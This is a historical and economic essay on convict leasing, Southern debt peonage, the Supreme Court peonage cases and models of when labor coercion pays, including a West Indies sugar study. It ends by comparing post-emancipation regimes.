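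In Georgia, the exposures of 1908 came just after a depression had reduced demand for prisoners. According to the EH.net review, contractors' bids for convicts had also risen to the level of free wages. This is hard to reconcile with Serafini's report that many brick and mining companies collapsed once they lost their convicts. The depression may have ruined them, or they may have been paying for convicts because convicts could not quit or join a union.

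The law that ended leasing in Georgia stopped the state from selling prisoners' labor to companies, but it forced them to build county roads instead. By 1911, 135 of the state's 146 counties were using convict labor. The chain gangs worked from sunup to sundown, and as many as twelve people slept in a cage about fifteen feet by seven.

Florida ended leasing in 1923, after a camp boss beat Martin Tabert to death. Tabert was a young white man from North Dakota whom a sheriff had arrested for riding a train without a ticket. Thousands of Black prisoners had died without causing a comparable reaction.

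Alabama held out longest, probably because it earned so much from its mines. An explosion at the Banner mine killed more than 120 prisoners in 1911, and the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company switched to free workers the next year. The state then took over the prison mines and sold the coal. From 1919 to 1922, mines produced 92 percent of the state's profits from convict labor, so moving prisoners to roads or farms would have been costly. But total state revenue then doubled, and convict labor's share of it fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. In 1924 a prisoner died after men lowered him into a vat of boiling water, which led to another investigation. Alabama stopped sending prisoners to the mines in 1928, when it could much better afford to lose the income.

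### How historians explain it

Convict leasing makes more sense as a threat to the far larger number of people who were still free than as a replacement for slave labor. *Punishment After Slavery* (Adamson, 1983) called leasing "a functional replacement for slavery", but Georgia's 2,000 leased felons in 1894 were less than half a percent of the number of people enslaved there in 1860, too few to replace their labor.

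Alex Lichtenstein's *Twice the Work of Free Labor* (1996) treats leasing as part of the South's industrial growth rather than a leftover from the plantation. Forced laborers built railroads and opened mines in places where employers struggled to keep free workers, and later built modern roads. Mancini emphasizes the states' empty treasuries, their need for cheap labor and a perceived rise in crime. He also stresses that leasing differed from slavery, above all because the lessee had no lasting investment in the worker.

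Blackmon calls the system slavery and follows it, together with debt peonage, into the 1940s. His approach shows what happened to a man like Cottenham better than a study of state budgets can. But most prisoners who survived eventually went free, and their children did not inherit their sentences. Lichtenstein's account best explains which industries wanted convicts, while Mancini's better explains the deaths and the different dates of abolition.

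### The exception today

The Thirteenth Amendment still makes an exception for punishment for crime. Davidson explains that since at least the 1940s, federal courts have almost always held that the amendment does not protect a convicted prisoner from forced work, even if his sentence did not include labor. Unions had long objected to competition from prisoners, and in 1940 a federal law banned most interstate trade in prison-made goods. About 80 percent of prison work is now maintenance, such as cooking and cleaning, so the state benefits mostly by saving wages.

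According to *Penal exception clause*, eight states had joined Rhode Island in removing the exception from their constitutions by February 2026. Fifteen state constitutions still had one, and the other 26 did not mention slavery or servitude. Colorado's voters removed theirs in 2018, but the state's prisons kept punishing people who refused to work. Harold Mortis and Richard Lilgerose, who had health problems and had recently caught COVID-19, lost sentence reductions for refusing kitchen duty.

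Mortis sued, and on 13 February 2026 a Denver judge ruled that Colorado was violating its own constitution, as CBS News' *Denver judge rules Colorado Department of Corrections violates state constitution* reported. She ordered prisons to stop using isolation to punish people for not working. Denver7's *Community advocates react to judge ruling* noted that the order would take effect after 28 days, giving the state time to appeal.

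Prisoners in Louisiana had to argue on narrower grounds. Men at Angola, the state penitentiary on the site of a former slave plantation, challenged forced field work in extreme heat as cruel punishment and disability discrimination. In May 2026 a federal judge found that the heat put them at serious risk and that officials knew it. He still refused to stop the work, because the state had made some improvements and a recent appeals court decision had made such orders harder to win, according to Law360's *Judge Denies Relief In Challenge To La. Forced Prison Labor* (2026).

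## Debt peonage in the American South

A sharecropper's contract usually expired after the harvest, but he still owed any debt he had run up during the year. He could generally leave anyway, though his landlord could sue him for any money he owed. Many sharecroppers were under heavier pressure to stay because they bought their food on credit, the lender had a claim on their crop, and they might find nobody else nearby who would lend to them. They could still leave if they found somewhere better. The arrangement became debt peonage when law or violence stopped a debtor from leaving until he had paid.

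In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court defined peonage as compulsory service based on a worker's debt to his master. Someone who works off a debt voluntarily can quit at any time and risk only a suit for damages, but a peon must keep working unless he pays the debt. The Court added that it did not matter whether the peon had initially agreed to the work.

### The crop lien and the store's two prices

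Cotton farmers earned almost nothing until autumn, so they bought food and other supplies on credit from country stores and paid after the harvest. *Debt Peonage in the Cotton South After the Civil War* (Ransom and Sutch, 1972) quotes an observer who thought this credit reduced farmers to "a coarse species of servile slavery". Ransom and Sutch's own explanation, as summarized in *Debt Peonage Re-examined* (Brown and Reynolds, 1973), starts with the South's failure to rebuild its commercial banks, which left farmers with few other places to borrow.

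A sharecropper had no land to offer as security, so Southern legislatures let farmers pledge a crop they had not yet grown. The pledge gave the lender a crop lien, the right to be paid from the cotton before the farmer could spend any of the proceeds. The landlord usually took his rent or share before the lender was paid.

The store charged more for goods bought on credit. Ransom and Sutch compared cash and credit prices in Georgia in the 1880s and calculated that the difference amounted to about 60 percent annual interest. The table shows how this could affect a family farming for half the crop. Its quantities and prices are invented, but the store's 30 percent markup for an average loan of six months matches their estimate.

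| | Cotton at 10 cents a pound | Cotton at 8 cents a pound |
|---|---|---|
| Crop of 3,000 pounds | $300 | $240 |
| Landlord's half | $150 | $120 |
| Family's half | $150 | $120 |
| Store bill for goods with a cash price of $100 | $130 | $130 |
| Result for the family | $20 left over | $10 still owed |

At 8 cents, the family ends a year of work in debt. If it could have paid cash, it would have had $20 left.

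Growing more food would also have helped the family. Suppose it gives up 600 pounds of cotton to grow food and needs only $60 worth of goods from the store. At 8 cents a pound, its half of the cotton brings $96, its bill with the markup is $78, and it ends the year $18 ahead. But the landlord's half falls by $24, and the merchant makes $12 less on his markup. Both had reason to insist on cotton, and a family that planted little else had to buy food on credit again the next spring.

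### The Peonage Act and Samuel Clyatt

Congress passed the Peonage Act on 2 March 1867 with New Mexico mainly in mind, where people had long worked for their creditors under customs from Spanish and Mexican rule. But the act covered every state and territory, and it voided all laws and customs that enforced labor to pay a debt. Anyone who held a person in peonage, arrested him for that purpose or returned him to it faced a fine of $1,000 to $5,000 or one to five years in prison.

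For three decades the act had little effect in the South. *Law, Labor, and Land in the Postbellum Cotton South* (Karnes 2000) dates the first federal peonage prosecution there to 1898, when the Justice Department charged William Eberhart in Georgia.

The U.S. Supreme Court first ruled on the Peonage Act in the case of Samuel Clyatt. In February 1901 he traveled from Georgia to Florida to find two Black men, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, who owed money to his firm. He had them arrested on Georgia warrants for larceny and took them back by force. The Court had little doubt that the larceny charges were an excuse. It held that the act was constitutional and applied to private citizens, even when no state law supported what they had done.

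But the Court overturned Clyatt's conviction and four-year sentence. Prosecutors had charged him with *returning* the men to peonage, but they had not shown that Gordon and Ridley had been peons before they left Georgia. A charge of arresting them to place them in peonage would have fitted the facts much better. Justice Harlan dissented, pointing to "barbarities of the worst kind", and thought the jury had heard enough evidence to convict. The decision confirmed that the federal government could punish peonage, but it also showed employers that a prosecution could fail because of one word in the charge.

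### Alonzo Bailey's fifteen dollars

Most employers could have a worker prosecuted at home without chasing him across a state line. The Alabama law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. State of Alabama* (1911) was officially a fraud law, which punished workers who took an advance on their wages while intending to cheat the employer. The state's highest court had required prosecutors to prove that the worker already meant to defraud his employer when he signed, and showing that he left early was not enough.

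Few prosecutors could prove what a worker had intended months earlier, so in 1903 the legislature made leaving without just cause and without repaying the advance prima facie evidence of fraud. A jury could convict on that evidence alone if the worker did not rebut it. In 1907 the legislature set the fine at double the employer's loss, up to $300, and gave half of it to the employer.

Alonzo Bailey made his contract with the Riverside Company on 26 December 1907. He received a $15 advance and promised to work for a year as a farmhand in Montgomery County for $12 a month. The company would keep $1.25 of each month's pay, so repaying the advance would take the full year. He worked through January and a few days of February, then left.

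The company's manager was the only witness at the trial. He testified that he and Bailey had been alone when they made the contract, and that Bailey had left without just cause and without returning the money. Bailey could not testify that he had meant to do the work when he signed, because Alabama's courts did not let defendants testify to intentions they had never told anyone. With no other witness to the agreement, he needed some outward evidence of good faith to rebut the presumption that he had meant to cheat the company.

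The jury convicted him and put the company's loss at the full $15, although the company could already have kept $1.25 of his January pay. The court fined him $30. If he had paid, half of the fine would have gone to the company, exactly replacing the advance. The penalty for not paying was 20 days of hard labor for the fine and another 116 for court costs.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, set Bailey's race aside and considered the law as if New York or Idaho had passed it. The Justice Department had pointed out that every reported case under the law involved a farm laborer. Hughes noticed that nobody could be punished for the supposed fraud if he did the work or returned the money. Whatever its stated purpose, the law therefore operated as a threat that kept indebted workers on the job. States could normally decide what counted as evidence, but they could not use a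 presumption to reach a result the Constitution forbade.

Hughes also dealt with the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for crime. A state could make a convict work, but it could not make it a crime to refuse to work for a creditor, because the exception would then cancel the ban on involuntary servitude. Bailey's consent did not change this, because breaking the contract made him liable for the employer's loss but did not entitle anyone to his labor.

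Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by Justice Horace Lurton. Holmes argued that every legal penalty for breaking a contract pushes people to keep their word. If an employer could sue for damages, he saw no reason a state could not add a fine, and jail for those who did not pay it. He also thought Alabama's presumption was reasonable, because a man who takes an advance at night and leaves in the morning has probably committed fraud, and a fair jury would acquit someone who left after eleven months.

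As Holmes argued, damages also put pressure on workers. But a farmhand who owned almost nothing had little to lose in a lawsuit and far more to fear from months in jail, which is why the criminal law was so useful to planters. Holmes also relied on juries to tell cheats from people who had simply quit, but Bailey's jury convicted him after hearing only that he had left without repaying his debt.

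Holmes said that laborers often took advances during the season and then left for higher pay at a neighboring plantation just when their employer needed them most, and he gave this as a reason to suspect fraud. Leaving for a better offer is also how a worker might raise his wages.

### Ed Rivers and his sureties

Alabama's criminal surety law was another way to make workers pay off private debts. A private person, the surety, could pay a convict's fine and court costs. The convict then repaid the surety by working for him under a contract the judge had approved, and leaving the job was a new crime.

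In May 1910 a court in Monroe County convicted Ed Rivers of petty theft, fined him $15 and charged him $43.75 in costs. J. A. Reynolds paid as his surety, and Rivers put his mark on a contract to work on Reynolds's plantation for $6 a month plus food, clothing and a place to sleep. He quit after about a month, and Reynolds had him arrested. The court fined him one cent for breaking the contract and charged him $87.05 in costs. G. W. Broughton became his new surety. The figures in the table come from *United States v. Reynolds*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1914.

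| Rivers's position | Debt | Length of service |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labor for the county, with no surety | $58.75 | At most 68 days |
| First contract, with Reynolds | $58.75 | 9 months and 24 days |
| Second contract, with Broughton | $87.06 | 14 months and 15 days |

After a month's work, Rivers owed almost 50 percent more than when he started. If he completed the second contract, he would serve a total of about fifteen and a half months, seven times as long as the county could have held him. This was largely because the county would have credited him 75 cents a day toward his costs, while Reynolds credited him about 20 cents.

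Another convict, E. W. Fields, was convicted of selling mortgaged property. He could have served less than four months for the county but agreed to work for Broughton for almost twenty months instead. Debts of this size were hard for a farmhand to pay off. AAIHS's *Mentha Morrison* describes a wife's efforts to get back her husband, Jackson Morrison, a Georgia farm worker who owed the state $100 in 1901. At Rivers's wage, he would have needed almost seventeen months to pay it.

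Holmes, who agreed with the result this time, supposed that impulsive people with little foresight would accept any relief from immediate pain. But Rivers may have sensibly preferred ten months on a farm to two months of hard labor for an Alabama county, especially if he expected to get along with the farmer. County prisoners could be leased to coal mines, where many had died.

The federal government had charged Reynolds and Broughton under the Peonage Act. They said they had acted lawfully, and Alabama's courts had reasoned that a surety took over the state's right to punish, so the convict had only changed masters. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. It noted that the state already had its money and that Rivers was working to repay Reynolds under threat of another arrest, which could lead to another contract and keep him chained to an "ever-turning wheel of servitude".

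The decision did not outlaw convict leasing. The Court repeated that a state could make prisoners work off their fines for its own benefit. Alabama could still lease Rivers to a mining company, although Reynolds could no longer lawfully hold him to the contract.

### Why peonage outlived the rulings

These decisions helped a worker only if he could reach a judge who would apply them. Local officials often sided with the employer or took part in the peonage. The Yale Law Journal comment *Negro Peonage and the Thirteenth Amendment* (1904) describes a peonage case in Savannah in which the county sheriff was one of the defendants and members of Congress helped the defense.

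Legislatures also rewrote laws that courts had struck down. In *Peonage*, the critic Hershaw compared such legislators to counterfeiters, who must make false money look as genuine as possible. Clark's *Labor Laws That Have Been Declared Unconstitutional* (1922) listed seven statutes on wage advances from five Southern states. Florida's legislature was especially persistent. It copied Alabama's law in 1907, removed the presumption of fraud in 1913 after Bailey's case, and restored it in 1919 when the state's supreme court rejected the version without it. It passed the law again in 1941 and 1943.

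Florida's judges could not have relied on the presumption in a contested trial. But few defendants contested their charges, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pollock v. Williams* (1944) shows. Pollock, a Black laborer who could not read, took a $5 advance in October 1942 and failed to work it off. The authorities arrested him the following January. Without a lawyer, he pleaded guilty the same day because he believed that owing an employer money and quitting made him guilty. The judge sentenced him to a $100 fine or, if he could not pay, 60 days in jail.

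A higher judge released him, but Florida's supreme court sent him back. It reasoned that the presumption had played no part because he had admitted his guilt. To appeal, he had to post a $500 bond, a hundred times his debt, which he could not have done without outside help.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the whole Florida law. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the legislature had repeatedly passed a presumption it knew to be unconstitutional, and that the only purpose he could find was to frighten defendants out of defending themselves. Florida already had a general law against fraud, so it did not need a special one to catch laborers who really did cheat. Jackson also wrote that the right to change employers protected workers who stayed. Without it, they had "no power below to redress", and their employer had no incentive to treat them better.

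Court rulings were even less useful against employers who relied on violence. In 1914 the Court condemned the practice in Alabama of employers acquiring workers by paying their fines. John S. Williams acquired workers the same way for his farm in Georgia. After federal agents visited the farm in 1921, he had eleven of his workers killed to keep them from testifying.

Federal prosecutors had usually needed to prove a debt to win a peonage case, so an employer who used force and kept no accounts was harder to convict. In December 1941 Attorney General Francis Biddle told prosecutors to treat such cases as slavery or involuntary servitude, even if they could not prove a debt. The United States had just entered the Second World War, and officials worried that its enemies would cite forced labor in the South in their propaganda.

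The Supreme Court also made peonage cases easier to bring. In *United States v. Gaskin* (1944), it allowed prosecutors to charge an employer for arresting a debtor to make him work, even though he did no work after the arrest. By then war industries were offering Black Southerners better jobs, and mechanical cotton pickers soon reduced the demand for farmhands, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in peonage came from prosecutions.

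### How common was it?

Scholars disagree about how many people were trapped, partly because they define peonage differently. Ransom and Sutch focused on credit. They used a credit-rating agency's directories to locate rural stores and concluded that most had little competition nearby. A merchant without rivals could set his own price and insist that customers grow cotton, which kept them dependent on him for food. This evidence shows that credit was expensive, but not that people who wanted to leave had to stay. Some of the 60 percent interest compensated merchants for the risk that a crop would fail or a customer would disappear.

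In *Competition and Coercion* (1977), Robert Higgs emphasized competition among landlords and merchants. Black families often moved after the harvest, and he estimated that Black incomes per person more than doubled between the late 1860s and 1900. By 1910, about a quarter of Black farm operators in the South owned land. Store debt could not have kept nearly everyone in place if so many families moved and some saved enough to buy land. But incomes started very low, and an average can rise while many families remain trapped in debt.

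*Debt peonage in postbellum Georgia* (Fishback 1989) is the best direct test of debt, using records from the state's agriculture department. Fishback found that debt left over after the harvest was not a major problem in the 1880s and that farmers were less likely to be in debt when their incomes rose. He also found, in support of Ransom and Sutch, that farmers who bought supplies were more likely to fall into debt and to depend on bought supplies again later. But this dependence did not change what they planted afterward, which counts against the idea that merchants used it to force farmers to grow cotton. Fishback could not settle whether stores had monopolies, because most of his results could be explained with or without them.

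Angelo (1995), in *Wage Labour Deferred*, argued that land tenure, labor laws and credit together trapped a majority of sharecroppers, and that looking at stores alone misses this. She also argued that planters gained more than merchants did. The labor laws make debt look more dangerous than store accounts alone suggest. But if peonage means that a worker could not leave, a majority seems too high, given how many sharecroppers moved each year.

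Official investigations give little indication of the total extent of peonage. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the federal Immigration Commission found probable peonage in every state except Oklahoma and Connecticut in 1910, but no general system of it. The worst cases of organized peonage it found may have been in Maine's lumber camps. However, the commission was studying immigrants, so its findings reveal little about Black farmhands in Alabama or Georgia.

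Even accurate figures on debt after the harvest would not show the coercion that someone like Bailey faced. He took his advance in late December and was due to finish repaying it a year later. If he had served out the contract, the figures would have counted him as free of debt, although he could have gone to jail for quitting at any time from January to December.

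## What the regimes had in common, and when coercion paid

Under most of the regimes that followed slavery, workers could be jailed for staying home, whether or not they had agreed to the work. This was true of Alonzo Bailey, who had signed a contract and taken an advance on his wages, and of Jamaican field apprentices in 1834, who had no say in whether they worked for their former owners.

| Regime | Legal basis | Who enforced it | Did the worker consent? | What blocked exit | What ended it |
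|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship in the British colonies, 1834–1838 | Act of Parliament and colonial laws | Special magistrates and local jailers | No | Punishment, and a high price for buying out the term | Colonial legislatures, under pressure from Britain |
| Indian indenture in British Guiana, 1838–1920 | Five-year contract and colonial labor laws | Magistrates and police | Yes, often on poor information | Arrest, prison and the cost of the passage home | Indian politicians' protests, then a halt to emigration in 1917 |
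| Chinese contract labor in Cuba, 1847–1880s | Eight-year contract, then compulsory recontracting | Planters, police and municipal depots | Often not, according to workers' testimony | Arrest as a runaway, or lack of a certificate | Closure of the trade through Macau in 1874, and a treaty in 1877 |
| Black Codes and later labor laws, from 1865 | State vagrancy, contract and enticement laws | Sheriffs and justices of the peace | Yes, but under threat of arrest for vagrancy | Lost wages, arrest, and fines on new employers | Army orders and Congress ended the openly racial rules; the others lasted for decades |
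| Convict leasing, 1860s–1928 | Criminal conviction and a lease | The lessee's guards | No | Guards, and court fees that lengthened sentences | State bans, at very different dates |
| Debt peonage, late 19th century to 1940s | Fraud and surety laws, or no law at all | Sheriffs, courts and private violence | Usually to the debt | Arrest or violence for leaving before paying | Supreme Court rulings, federal prosecutions and better jobs elsewhere |

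These regimes all used punishment, not just lawsuits for damages, to stop workers from quitting. The exception was convict leasing, where the workers were already prisoners.

The law gave most workers some protection, but people close to the employers administered it. Planters set the price of an apprentice's freedom, and a Mississippi justice of the peace decided whether a farmhand had good cause to leave. Employers also rarely paid the full cost of enforcement. Britain paid the special magistrates, for example, and Southern convicts worked off the sheriff's fees.

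### What difference consent made

A planter who wanted Indian laborers had to offer terms that some people would accept, or pay a recruiter to make the terms sound acceptable. The contracts therefore included wages and medical care. A former owner did not have to attract apprentices, and a mining company did not have to attract convicts, so neither had much reason to offer more than bare subsistence.

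Signing a contract did not make all the later work voluntary. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) quotes a 1930 international convention that defined compulsory labor as work done under threat of a penalty and not volunteered for. A woman who willingly signed an indenture in Calcutta arguably fell outside this definition that day, but she fit it much better two years later if she wanted to leave and could be jailed for leaving.

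Employers and officials could also get workers' consent by making the alternative worse. Mississippi farmhands faced arrest for vagrancy if they refused work, and Ed Rivers faced hard labor for the county.

### When coercion pays

An employer gains from forcing someone to work only if the free wage exceeds the worker's keep by more than the cost of enforcement and lost effort:

*free wage − keep > enforcement + lost effort*

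The free wage is what the employer would have to pay a willing worker for the same job. Keep is whatever he must give a forced worker, including food, housing and any small wage the law requires. Enforcement covers guards, rewards for catching runaways and days in court. Lost effort is the value he loses because a forced worker does less work or does it badly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a free farmhand costs a planter $120 a year and a forced one costs $60 to keep. The planter saves $60 by using force, but he spends $25 on enforcement and loses $20 worth of work, so he gains $15. If the free wage falls to $100, he saves only $40 and coercion loses him $5. If the county then takes over $15 of the enforcement cost, he gains $10 at taxpayers' expense. This is one reason employers cared so much about who paid for enforcement.

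A state that leases out prisoners can take the employer's gain by charging for them. If it charges the planter $10 in this last case, he gains nothing over hiring free workers. Contractors' bids for Georgia's convicts had reached the level of free wages by 1908.

Yearly averages also leave out the harvest, when a sugar planter might pay extra for workers who could not leave. The condition considers only profit, but some white Southerners wanted control over Black people for its own sake.

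### Domar on scarce labor and free land

Coercion is most profitable when free wages are high, so one would expect more of it where labor is scarce. Domar (1970) revived this idea in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, taking it from the historian Kliuchevsky's description of Russia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

If a country has so much good land that any family can start a farm, nobody will work for a landowner for less than he could earn farming for himself, so landowners cannot live off other people's work. Domar's example was the American North, where most farmers worked their own land.

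If the government gives a favored class the sole right to own land, peasants have to work for somebody in that class, but they can still move from one estate to another. Each landowner has more land than his workers can farm, so landowners bid wages up to the value of what an extra worker produces. When land is plentiful, an extra worker produces almost as much as anyone else, and little is left for the landowner. He can live well only if the government also stops the peasants from moving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two can.

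As the population grows, land becomes crowded and an extra worker adds less to the harvest. In the example above, the free wage might fall from $120 to $70. The planter would then save $10 by forcing someone to work but still spend $45 to do it. He would do better to free his workers and collect rent.

British planters' expectations in 1838 fit this argument well. Planters in Barbados and Antigua owned and farmed nearly all the land, so they expected emancipation to change little, according to *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015). In British Guiana and Trinidad, where former slaves could settle on empty land, planters expected wages to rise sharply. Those two colonies later imported far more Indian laborers than the rest of the British Caribbean.

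Domar argued that scarce labor could produce serfdom only if landowners also had a government willing to tie workers down, and he treated politics as something his theory could not explain. He found Western Europe especially hard to explain, because serfdom did not return there after the Black Death killed a large part of the population in the fourteenth century and made labor scarce. Klein and Ogilvie tested his argument on Bohemia and found that economic conditions helped shape serfdom there, though politics and other factors could also affect it.

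### Why scarcity can also weaken coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain how a shortage of workers could lead to more coercion in one place and less in another. In their model, an employer has a project, such as a field of cane, that is more likely to succeed if the worker tries harder. The employer cannot tell how hard she tried, so he pays her after a success and punishes her after a failure.

Before she starts, he also decides how much to spend on what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "guns". These include guards, friendly courts, confiscated identity papers and anything else that could hurt a worker who turns down the job. She accepts if the job is at least as good as refusing it, and refusing gives her the outside option minus the harm he can do to her on the way out. The lowest wage he can pay her after a success is therefore:

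*payment for effort + outside option − threatened harm*

An extra dollar's worth of threatened harm cuts this wage by a dollar, but the employer pays the wage only when the project succeeds. The threat therefore saves him 50 cents on average if the project succeeds half the time, and 90 cents if it succeeds nine times in ten. He adds threats until the next one would cost as much as it saves. Because more effort makes success more likely, the employers who want the most effort also threaten the most.

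In this model, an employer makes fewer threats against a worker who has somewhere better to go. Her outside option makes her effort more expensive, so he settles for less of it. He then pays for success less often, which reduces what he gains by threatening her.

A shortage of workers then affects coercion in two opposite ways. Employers produce less in total, which raises the price of what they sell and makes each worker's effort more valuable. This leads to more coercion, and is close to Domar's point. But a shortage also raises wages in towns and on free farms, which improves workers' outside option and leads to less coercion. The result depends on whether the value of effort or the outside wage rises more. Suppose a successful project is worth $100 and a worker could earn $60 elsewhere. If a plague raises these to $120 and $70, the gap grows from $40 to $50 and coercion increases. If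 the outside wage rises to $90 instead, the gap shrinks to $30 and coercion declines.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this could explain why western and eastern Europe diverged. In the west, serfs could run away to towns that were short of workers after the Black Death. In the east, towns were few and weak, and Western Europeans were paying well for grain. When the population fell there, landlords restricted peasants' freedom further. This reading of the history is plausible, but it doesn't test the model, because nobody measured the two effects separately.

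A worker's outside option also depends on what other employers do, because someone who runs away from one may end up with another who makes the same threats. Each dollar's worth of harm that employers typically threaten lowers her outside option by one dollar if the chance of that is one in two, and by four dollars if the chance is four in five. So each planter who helped catch runaways made it easier for his neighbors to hold their workers.

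Workers in the model also have a reason to hide their abilities. Employers gain more from threatening a more productive worker, so she ends up worse off. Something similar happened in Jamaica, where apprentices with a good reputation paid more for their freedom, and in Alabama, where coal officials used false reports to lengthen the sentences of experienced convict miners. A slave market also makes enslaved people worse off in the model, because the most productive employers can pay the highest prices and also use the most coercion.

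In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion always increases effort. A free worker in the model has no savings, so her employer cannot make her pay for a failure. Rewards alone get him less effort than he wants, and threats make up the difference. This fits the finding by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slaves in the American South were highly productive. But on the Latium estate in Jamaica, wage workers at their best dug about three times as many cane holes as slaves had. Coercion can therefore greatly reduce effort or increase it, depending on the work and on what the employer would otherwise pay.

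In the model, coercion always lowers total welfare, even when it raises effort. A dollar's worth of threatened harm makes the worker a full dollar worse off but saves the employer less than a dollar, because some projects fail, and the employer also has to pay for the guns.

The model fits some of the post-slavery regimes better than others. It starts with a worker who is already matched with one employer, and employers do not compete to hire her. This describes an indentured laborer assigned to an estate well, but it poorly describes the cotton South in January, when planters had to bid for sharecroppers whose contracts had ended. The model also assumes that each employer pays for his own guns, though Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that employers have often acted together to coerce workers, through the police and the courts.

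### Sugar, wages and prison in the British West Indies

Dippel and colleagues studied employers who acted together in this way. They collected data on wages, imprisonment rates and exports in 14 sugar colonies from 1838 to 1913, using the Colonial Blue Books, the yearly statistical returns that colonies sent to London. They found that wages were unrelated to the price of sugar, although that price fell by three quarters over the period, which should have lowered wages on sugar islands.

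In many colonies, at least half of the workers left the plantations between August 1838 and early autumn, and wages jumped. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their level before emancipation. Dippel and colleagues attribute the fall to the planters' growing skill at using the law, although the loss of Britain's tariff protection from 1846 probably accounts for part of it.

Much of this law restricted access to land. The Crown owned 83 percent of Trinidad and kept it off the market until Indian laborers arrived in large numbers. Elsewhere, governments sold land only in large lots and banned poor people from pooling their money to buy an estate. Jamaica had about 10,000 squatters by 1844. Magistrates there, many of them former overseers, treated trespass as theft, so someone could go to jail for setting foot on an abandoned plantation. A trespass case set off the Morant Bay rebellion of 1865,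 in which about 600 people died.

The planters' power lasted much longer in some colonies than in others. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, a summary by the same researchers, compares Barbados with its neighbor St. Vincent. Barbados is low and flat, and more than 95 percent of it belonged to plantations. Its freed people lived on the planters' garden plots, and constables arrested those who refused to leave when evicted. St. Vincent's hilly interior was fertile but unsuitable for sugar, and 70 percent of the island was unsold public land. Freed people moved onto this land and farmed for themselves, and the government could do little to stop them.

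In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes wrecked the sugar mills, and sugar prices were too low to justify rebuilding them. Many planters abandoned their land, and former slaves raised livestock on it. Over about 20 years, wages there rose by a factor of roughly 2.7 relative to wages in Barbados. Imprisonment fell in the Virgin Islands and rose in Barbados.

To measure this across all 14 colonies, Dippel and colleagues used sugar's share of a colony's exports as a sign of planters' strength. They estimated how wages and imprisonment changed with that share and with the price of sugar, allowing for lasting differences between colonies. The table converts the estimates from a 2017 revision of their paper into percentages.

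| Colonies, 1838–1913 | Effect of cheaper sugar on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Combined | Change in imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in sugar, such as Barbados and Antigua | −21% | 0% | −21% | 0% |
| Gave up about half, such as Trinidad | −21% | +27% | 0% | −29% |
| Gave up sugar, such as Grenada and the Virgin Islands | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

This would explain why wages and prices seemed unrelated. Cheap sugar reduced the demand for workers, but it also ruined many planters and left the rest with less power to keep people off the land. Other crops did not have the same effect as sugar. Wages were higher, for example, where cocoa, limes or livestock made up more of a colony's exports.

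Rising wages could also have caused sugar's decline, because freed people who found better-paid work of their own would have left the plantations. Dippel and colleagues therefore looked at declines that workers could not have caused. They mapped which land suited sugarcane, using temperature, rainfall, soil and slope, and recorded where hurricanes struck. Their estimates barely changed when they used these data.

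But the same hills that were bad for sugar gave freed people somewhere to farm, which would have raised wages even if no magistrate had changed his behavior. In an earlier draft, *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2016), Dippel, Greif and Trefler recognized a related problem, that land suited to other crops could raise wages directly, and added a model of crop choice to deal with it. The evidence is therefore strong that outside options raised wages, but weaker on how much of the rise came from less coercion. The estimate on VoxEU that reduced coercion accounts for about three quarters of the rise seems more precise than the data allow.

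Imprisonment is a rough measure too, because the Blue Books do not record why people went to prison. A historian of Grenada found that two thirds of court cases there between 1850 and 1890 involved land, labor and similar coercive laws. Dippel and colleagues assume other colonies were much the same.

The size of the effect also changes from one version of the study to another, though its direction does not. The table implies that a complete collapse of the plantations would have raised wages by about 55 percent if the price of sugar had stayed the same. The 2016 draft says wages would have doubled, and VoxEU says halving the planters' power raised them by 60 percent.

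Dippel and colleagues also estimated that indentured immigration lowered wages in British Guiana by about a fifth. This estimate warrants caution, because the same formula implies that wages would have been 14 percent lower in a colony with only 2,500 immigrants. An effect that large from so few people suggests that the colonies importing workers differed in some other way.

Barbados does not fit well with Domar's argument that free land makes it more profitable to tie workers down. The island had almost no free land, so its planters should have had the least to gain from coercion, yet imprisonment there rose. This was probably because coercion was easy. Planters owned everything on the island, so a constable could easily find someone who had refused to work. Free land makes workers much harder to tie down.

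Rising prices increased coercion in other places, just as falling prices had reduced it in the West Indies. Saleh's *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor* lists several studies in which booming trade led to more coercion. Puerto Rican landowners, for example, used more coercion when the price of coffee rose. In Britain, where workers could be prosecuted for breach of contract until 1875, employers took more of them to court when business was good and other firms were offering better pay.

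### What legal freedom changed

Even where planters kept much of their power, emancipation greatly changed family life. An owner could no longer sell a man's wife or children to pay a debt. Couples could marry legally, and parents could at least argue in court for their claim to their children. Southern judges took some children from their parents and bound them to masters, but a bound child became free at a known age, and her own children would be born free.

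Freed people also worked less. Ransom and Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom*, estimated that rural Black Southerners worked roughly a third fewer hours per person than they had under slavery. Fewer women and children worked in the fields, and those who did worked fewer days a year and shorter hours. Other economists have disputed the size of the decline. Planters complained of a labor shortage, but the reduced work gave families time to look after children, grow food or go to school.

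Planters also lost the gang system, in which overseers drove lines of workers across a field at a set pace. They tried to continue it with hired labor, but freed people would not accept it at the wages planters were willing to pay, and many families became sharecroppers instead. Planters could use vagrancy laws to pressure a man into signing a contract, but not to restore the gang system.

Crop output also fell, but Hornbeck and Logan argue in *One Giant Leap* that emancipation was still a large economic gain, because the usual figures leave out what slavery cost enslaved people. In their lower estimate, as described by Chicago Booth, a year of an enslaved person's labor was worth about $60 to the owner, while freed people generally refused to do the same gang labor for $100. Slavery therefore destroyed at least $40 of value per person each year, which for four million people was about 4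 percent of the country's 1860 output. The higher estimates reach 35 percent, but they depend on the value placed on freedom itself, which nobody can measure well. Even the lower estimate shows how an owner could profit from forced labor that cost the worker far more than the owner gained.

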